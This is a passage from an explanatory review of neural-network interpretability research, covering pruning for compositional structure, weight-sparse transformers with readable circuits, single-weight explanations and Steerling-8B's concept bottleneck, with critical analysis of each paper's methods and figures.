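They then developed a pruning method for networks that start out fully connected. It compares the activation maps of the units in each layer and finds each unit's closest match. If the two maps are similar enough, it deletes one of the units at random. It then trains the network further and repeats the process. This reduced a skull network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units showed clearer shapes and more consistent symmetry. Three standard pruning methods did not produce this structure in networks of similar size, so the number of weights alone cannot explain the structure.

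The threshold for "similar enough" is one divided by the number of active units in the layer, so with 50 active units, a cosine similarity only just over 0.02 is enough. The method therefore removes many units that are nearly unrelated to their closest match, as well as near-copies. It may work because the remaining units have activation maps that are close to perpendicular.

Depth seemed to matter even more. The skull network was best organised with 12 layers, and Do and colleagues report that the structure disappeared completely with 11 or 13. The best depth differed between pictures. They suggest estimating it from how well the image file compresses, but they allow a margin of six layers either way, which is far too wide if one layer is enough to destroy the structure. Training many networks from different seeds at each depth would show how much of the peak is due to chance.

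The score is also hard to interpret. The researchers changed each nonzero weight in turn and had a vision-language model compare the pictures. According to the main text, a weight counts as compositional if the picture still shows the same object. A weight with no effect would pass this test, so a high score could mean that the network is robust without being well organised. In the appendix's prompt, however, the model is asked whether the content has changed meaningfully, so "yes" means nearly the opposite. The images of the units are more convincing evidence than the scores, though the researchers judged the images by eye.

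### A theory of the best depth

Do and colleagues explain the peak by estimating what share of all low-loss networks are compositional. For a task with P parts and a network with L layers of W units, they give the upper limit

W! / [(W − P)! W^(P(L−1))]

This shrinks quickly as the network becomes wider or deeper. They also argue that the network needs at least log₂(P + 1) layers, rounded up, to combine the parts in pairs. The best depth would then be this minimum.

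The numbers are inconsistent. For three parts, the theory predicts that the best network has two layers of six units, and the formula gives 120/216 = 0.56. The paper's table gives 0.0026 for the same case, which matches an intermediate step of the proof. According to the text, the share should be close to 1, but an upper limit could not show that even if the numbers agreed.

The theory does not explain the skull result either. For the best depth to be 12, the network would need at least 2,048 parts, but the pruned network has only 343 weights. If the 24 distinct patterns in the evolved skull network are its parts, the theory predicts a best depth of 5.

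Preliminary results, from ten runs for each size, give some support to the predicted effect of width. In a simpler task, networks learned to add together as many as three striped patterns. Networks six units wide were the most likely to have specialised units in their first hidden layer, and wider ones were less likely to. This seems to conflict with Jermyn and colleagues' finding that wider layers have more monosemantic units, but they counted those units, whereas Do and colleagues averaged over all active units. Redundant mixed units in a wide layer would therefore lower Do and colleagues' score.

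The same pruning method produced no visible organisation when a single network learned all three Picbreeder images, which makes it doubtful that the method would work on large networks. Large models have to learn far more than three things, and there may be no single depth that suits everything they learn.

### Modules that people still cannot read

A network can be perfectly modular and still be hard to understand. Suppose one module handles colour and brightness, another handles shape and size, and no connections run between them. If the layers are linear, rotating the activations within each module can mix colour with brightness and shape with size. The normalised cut stays at 0 because the rotation adds no connections between the modules. A researcher could tell which module handles colour, but no unit in it would represent colour alone.

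Separate wiring does not guarantee separate functions. Two unconnected modules that receive the same inputs could each learn half of every task. Béna and Goodman's weakly specialised modules are a milder case of this overlap. The experts in a mixture of experts are separate by design, but a single expert can still respond to a miscellaneous set of word fragments.

A unit that is not modular can still be easy to label. In the data without blue circles, the unit for colour + shape mixes two factors, so it is not modular by Dorrell and colleagues' definition. But it responds only to red squares, so "red square" is an accurate label for it.

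Units in a modular network can also seem to mix several factors when the person analysing them does not know all the factors. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each unit represented one object. When they analysed the units as if only two of the objects existed, the units for the third seemed to respond to a mixture of the other two. Some units in a language model could seem polysemantic for the same reason.

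## Language models trained to be readable

In simulations of evolution, penalizing each connection made networks more modular. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) imposed a much stricter limit on language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training transformers with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which should make the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

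### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions. They were trained on Python code generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

The optimiser is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. After each step, the training program keeps only the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough to displace another. Training starts with a dense network, and the share of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero at the end. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each layer.

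The model keeps one dense part, a table that adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token. Its entries have an obvious meaning, and without the table the sparse weights would have to memorise which tokens often follow each other.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to measure interpretability, each requiring the model to choose between two next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different syntax to add to each.

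For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. A node in this search is a neuron, an attention channel, or the reading or writing of one residual coordinate. Each node i has an adjustable number τᵢ. If τᵢ is positive, the node works normally, and otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. The search minimises

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

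where λ sets how much each extra node costs. Switching a node on or off is a sudden jump, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so the search uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place.

The researchers then adjusted the number of nodes until the task loss was 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. They counted the edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, and averaged the counts over the tasks. Because such searches can miss small circuits, they tuned the search settings separately for each combination of model and task.

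Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text. The ratio was roughly the same at every target loss, not only at 0.15. Fixing only the circuit's nodes at their average values severely damaged performance on the task.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how edges are counted. The search removes nodes but not individual edges, and in a dense model nearly every possible edge between the remaining nodes is nonzero. If ten nodes read from ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, even if 90 have almost no effect. Gao and colleagues say that removing edges directly would be better.

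### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses attention, in which each token has a query, a key and a value. For each token, attention gives more weight to earlier tokens whose keys match its query, then adds up their values in proportion to those weights.

1. The first feedforward layer turns the opening quotation mark into two signals. The first is positive for either kind of mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
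2. A much later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value.
3. When the string is due to end, the last token has a positive query, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
4. A positive result makes the model predict a double quotation mark, and a negative result makes it predict a single one.

Suppose the query is 8, and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at 50 other tokens. The attention weights are proportional to e⁸ ≈ 2,981 for the opening mark and 1 for each of the others, so the mark gets 98% of the weight. If the second signal is +1 or −1, the last token receives +0.98 or −0.98.

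Gao and colleagues checked several parts of this account. The query seemed not to depend on the text, so they fixed it at a constant value across all the training data. This raised the loss only about a fifth as much as removing the query did. One node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, in ordinary code as well as in the task. They picked that node by hand, and others were less clean. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network.

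### Predicting when a model will fail

A second circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Another head compares this average with a threshold, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average is above the threshold.

This description predicts that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is lower than the 0.1 from a flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the model did make this mistake. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the weakness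 is not limited to sparse networks.

These predictions are stronger evidence of understanding than a low edge count, because they concern inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit. But the bracket circuit took more manual work. The researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The six channels in their account have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217.

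A third circuit tracks a variable's type in two steps. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues call this circuit only partly interpretable. They chose all three circuits for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day to analyse, so the circuits for the other tasks may be harder to explain.

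### Sparsity, width and capability

| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| Wider layers, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| Longer training | Better | Usually larger |

Sparsity therefore makes circuits smaller but reduces capability, while extra width increases capability and makes circuits smaller. For the same number of connections, a wider network has more places to put them and fewer per neuron. This agrees with the toy models, in which wider layers could give more features their own units. The result for longer training resembles that for the ResNet-50 whose units became less readable as its accuracy improved.

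Gao and colleagues also tried to replace each node's activations with two values, one for "on" and one for "off". If this works, an explanation of the node doesn't have to account for differences in how strongly it activates. The results were noisy, but the replacement generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights. The sparsest models may therefore have the smallest circuits but nodes that are harder to describe completely.

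Many nodes are still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful to the network. Their layers may also be too narrow, with thousands of units, whereas large sparse autoencoders have millions of latents. Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to keep the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

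### The cost of sparse weights

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better methods could remove some of the excess, for example by reducing the number of neurons that stop responding to any input during training. But much of it arises because modern AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its block-multiplying circuits, compared with about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and that building the most capable models this way will therefore not be feasible.

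They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate the activations at each layer from one model to the other. One extra loss penalises translation errors. Another penalises differences from the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

If the bridges work, a researcher can find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it and transfer the change to the dense model. Gao and colleagues tested this with a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark and transferred the change that would make the sparse model treat the mark as single. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed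 a weaker effect.

The researchers call these two examples preliminary. The examples show that a direction found through the sparse model can influence the dense one, but not that both models reach their answers by the same steps.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A small circuit explains a model's behaviour on one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short description can identify every situation where a single weight matters.

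For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule f, they kept the weight at zero except where the rule applied, then did the opposite. If L is the original loss, L₀ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight active only where the rule applies, then

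recovery = 1 − (L_f − L) / (L₀ − L)

The inverse score uses the same formula, with the weight active only where the rule does not apply. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. If restoring the weight where the rule applies recovers 90% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else recovers 15%, the score is 0.85.

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a rule that applied everywhere could get a perfect score. A random rule that applies to half the tokens scores about 0.5.

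A good score could still be luck, so they tested each rule on new text. The strictest measure, the robust rate, requires a rule's average score over ten further samples of text to be high and reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
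| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in feedforward layers. The abstract gives a higher figure, 12 to 31% of weights, which matches neither the robust rates of the two sparse models nor their rates on one new sample. The paper does not show how this range was calculated, so the robust rates are safer to use. The range may refer to weights with large effects, since the paper also reports that up to 20–30% of those are interpretable in the sparse models.

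The fairest comparison is between the two models that Drori (2026) trained on SimpleStories, the varied collection of stories described earlier. They have the same architecture, but about 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero. For every 100,000 weights, the sparse model would have about 2,000 nonzero ones, of which about 190 would pass the robust test and about 1,800 would fail. The dense model would have about 1,500 that pass and 98,500 that fail. Sparsity therefore helps mainly by leaving much less to explain.

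Weights in dense models also tend to have smaller effects, which makes any rule harder to verify. But the sparse models still had higher pass rates when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models kept the same order. The exact percentages therefore depend on how well the language model writes rules as well as on the networks.

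Most of the rules concern a single token or its immediate neighbours. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark can open or close a string. A rule that could also use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83. Weights with more abstract roles could fail the test even if they have a simple meaning, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their rates as lower limits.

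Single weights can also show details that a neuron's label omits. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its input weights increase its activity for those verbs, some reduce it for verbs of thought, such as "believed", and others respond to punctuation.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit is faithful if it does the task the same way the whole model does. The search looks for any small set of nodes with a low loss, so it could find one that does the task differently. Drori raises this possibility in the title of the post that introduced the two models, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

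Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not strict enough to settle the question. Fixing the unused nodes at their averages removes variation that the model might depend on. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, replaces each unused node's activation with its value on other, randomly chosen text. It also requires that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. The circuits do not fully pass either part of this test. Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final outputs to improve its predictions, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

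In their defence, the researchers argue that unnatural average values should harm performance much more often than they help, so the method is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. They also cite the damage from removing a circuit. This damage shows that the whole model depends on those nodes, but not that it uses them as the researchers describe. The predictions about long lists and misleading comments do test that description, but only for the bracket circuit.

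### Routing predictions through named concepts

Another approach leaves the layers dense and changes what happens just before the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model from Guide Labs. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

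An ordinary transformer passes its final activations h directly to the output layer. Steerling-8B first rewrites them as

h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ is the activation of named concept i and Kᵢ is its direction. The second sum covers concepts without names in the same way, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so each token's score is an exact sum of contributions from the three parts. For example, if a concept for Mediterranean cooking adds 4 to the score of "olive" at an activation of 1, it adds 2 at an activation of 0.5.

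The model has more than 33,000 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. To get the names, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages. They then grouped the tags into concepts and trained a classifier to label the whole training collection. The labels apply to passages, not single tokens, so training combines a concept's activations over the tokens in a passage:

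probability that the concept is present = 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ)

If only two tokens activate a concept, at 0.5 and 0.4, the probability is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. Training compares this probability with the passage's label.

People rated how well the concept names fitted words typical of the labelled passages. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. These ratings are good evidence that the names suit the passages, but they do not test what the model's activations represent, because the researchers chose the names before training the model.

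To evaluate the model itself, they used a language model to rate how well the tokens that each concept promotes fit its name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. They also report an average error of 0.002 in predicting which concepts are present, but this is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a passage has about ten of the 33,000 concepts, a model that ignored the text and always predicted the average frequency would have an error of about 0.003.

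### How much of a prediction has no name

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the token scores after the second stage of training. That figure includes named and unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction people can read. For example, if named concepts contribute 2, unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, concepts account for 8/9 of the total, or 89%, but named concepts account for only 2/9, or 22%.

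The measure also ignores signs. If named concepts contribute 5, unnamed concepts contribute −4 and the remainder contributes 1, the remainder accounts for half of the total of 2. The reported contribution of the named and unnamed concepts together would still be 90%, because their absolute values add up to 9 out of 10.

The unnamed concepts can carry much of the information, because they are trained to reproduce whatever the named ones miss. Another penalty discourages the two groups from carrying the same information, but it does not require the named group to carry most of it. In its later stages, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token. This shortens the list of contributions, but up to four-fifths of its entries have no label.

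A named concept can also carry information that its name does not cover, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to the output would be exact, but its label would leave out gender. To discourage leakage, they sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the correct labels during training. They phased this out in the second stage so that the model would learn to work without labels, but doing so also removed some of the protection against leakage.

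### The cost of concepts in capability

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks before instruction training. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, scored between 48.2% and 67.3% and averaged 57.8%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five similar models averaged 45.4%.

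These comparisons cannot isolate the cost of the concepts, because the models also differ in their data and training. Madsen and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with smaller models. They trained ordinary and diffusion language models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The loss falls approximately as a power of the computation C:

loss ∝ C^α

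The module changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 in ordinary models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. This exponent describes how fast the loss improves with scale, so models with the module improved faster over this range, whereas Madsen and colleagues describe the difference as a small, fixed offset. The likely reason for the faster improvement is that the module put the smallest models at the greatest disadvantage. It makes up about 89% of the parameters when the ordinary layers have 10 million, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The experiment gives no sign that the module harms performance more as models grow, but the faster improvement may not continue once the module is a small part of the model.

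The remainder ε shows a clearer trade-off. Removing it would force everything through the concepts and raise their reported contribution to 100%, but in a small-scale test this reduced capability so much that Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder.

### Using a concept to change the output

If a concept's direction is labeled correctly, adding it to the activations should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 concepts after the first stage of training. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it was written.

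| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Adding the direction brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but made the writing worse. It often failed for less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The researchers could not have predicted this from the exact sum at the output, because they added the direction in earlier layers, and later layers could change it or not use it.

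They then trained the model to respond to such changes, and its combined score rose to 1.15. This training makes the concepts more useful for control, but the new score is weaker evidence about what the model had originally learned, because the training directly rewarded the behaviour that the test measures.

### Tracing outputs to training examples

Steerling-8B can also list training passages that resemble its output, which it finds by comparing representations. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that these passages caused the output. They contrast this method with PRISM, a model by Ley and colleagues (2026) that looks up related training data through a layer of learned prototypes. A prototype is a reference point that can stand for a group of similar examples.

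Prototypes don't require a list of concepts in advance, but a person has to infer what each prototype represents from its examples. If the examples are all recipes from Greek newspapers, the prototype could represent food, Greece or newspaper style.

### Whether this amounts to understanding

The two approaches make different parts of the model readable. A weight-sparse circuit shows how the model reaches an answer on one task at a time. A concept module describes every prediction in the same terms, but ordinary dense layers still calculate which concepts are active, so only the last step is readable. If Steerling-8B made the bracket mistake, a list of concepts might show that "nested lists" had contributed too little, but not that the model was averaging over too many tokens.

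Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. They define an inherently interpretable model as one that can reliably answer certain questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, and they explicitly do not claim that people can understand the entire model. Their definition also requires the concepts to account for a minimum share of each prediction, but does not specify that share. The requirement would be stricter if only named concepts counted toward it.

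Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim make a similarly limited claim, because their rules identify when a weight matters but not what it calculates. Gao and colleagues say circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if the method scales well, so people might need automated tools to understand them. They also think capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

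One suggestion for the most capable models is to train a sparse model with bridges on only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusing requests, rather than trying to explain the whole model. This would require far less computation, but the resulting circuits would describe the model only on the kinds of text the researchers had chosen.
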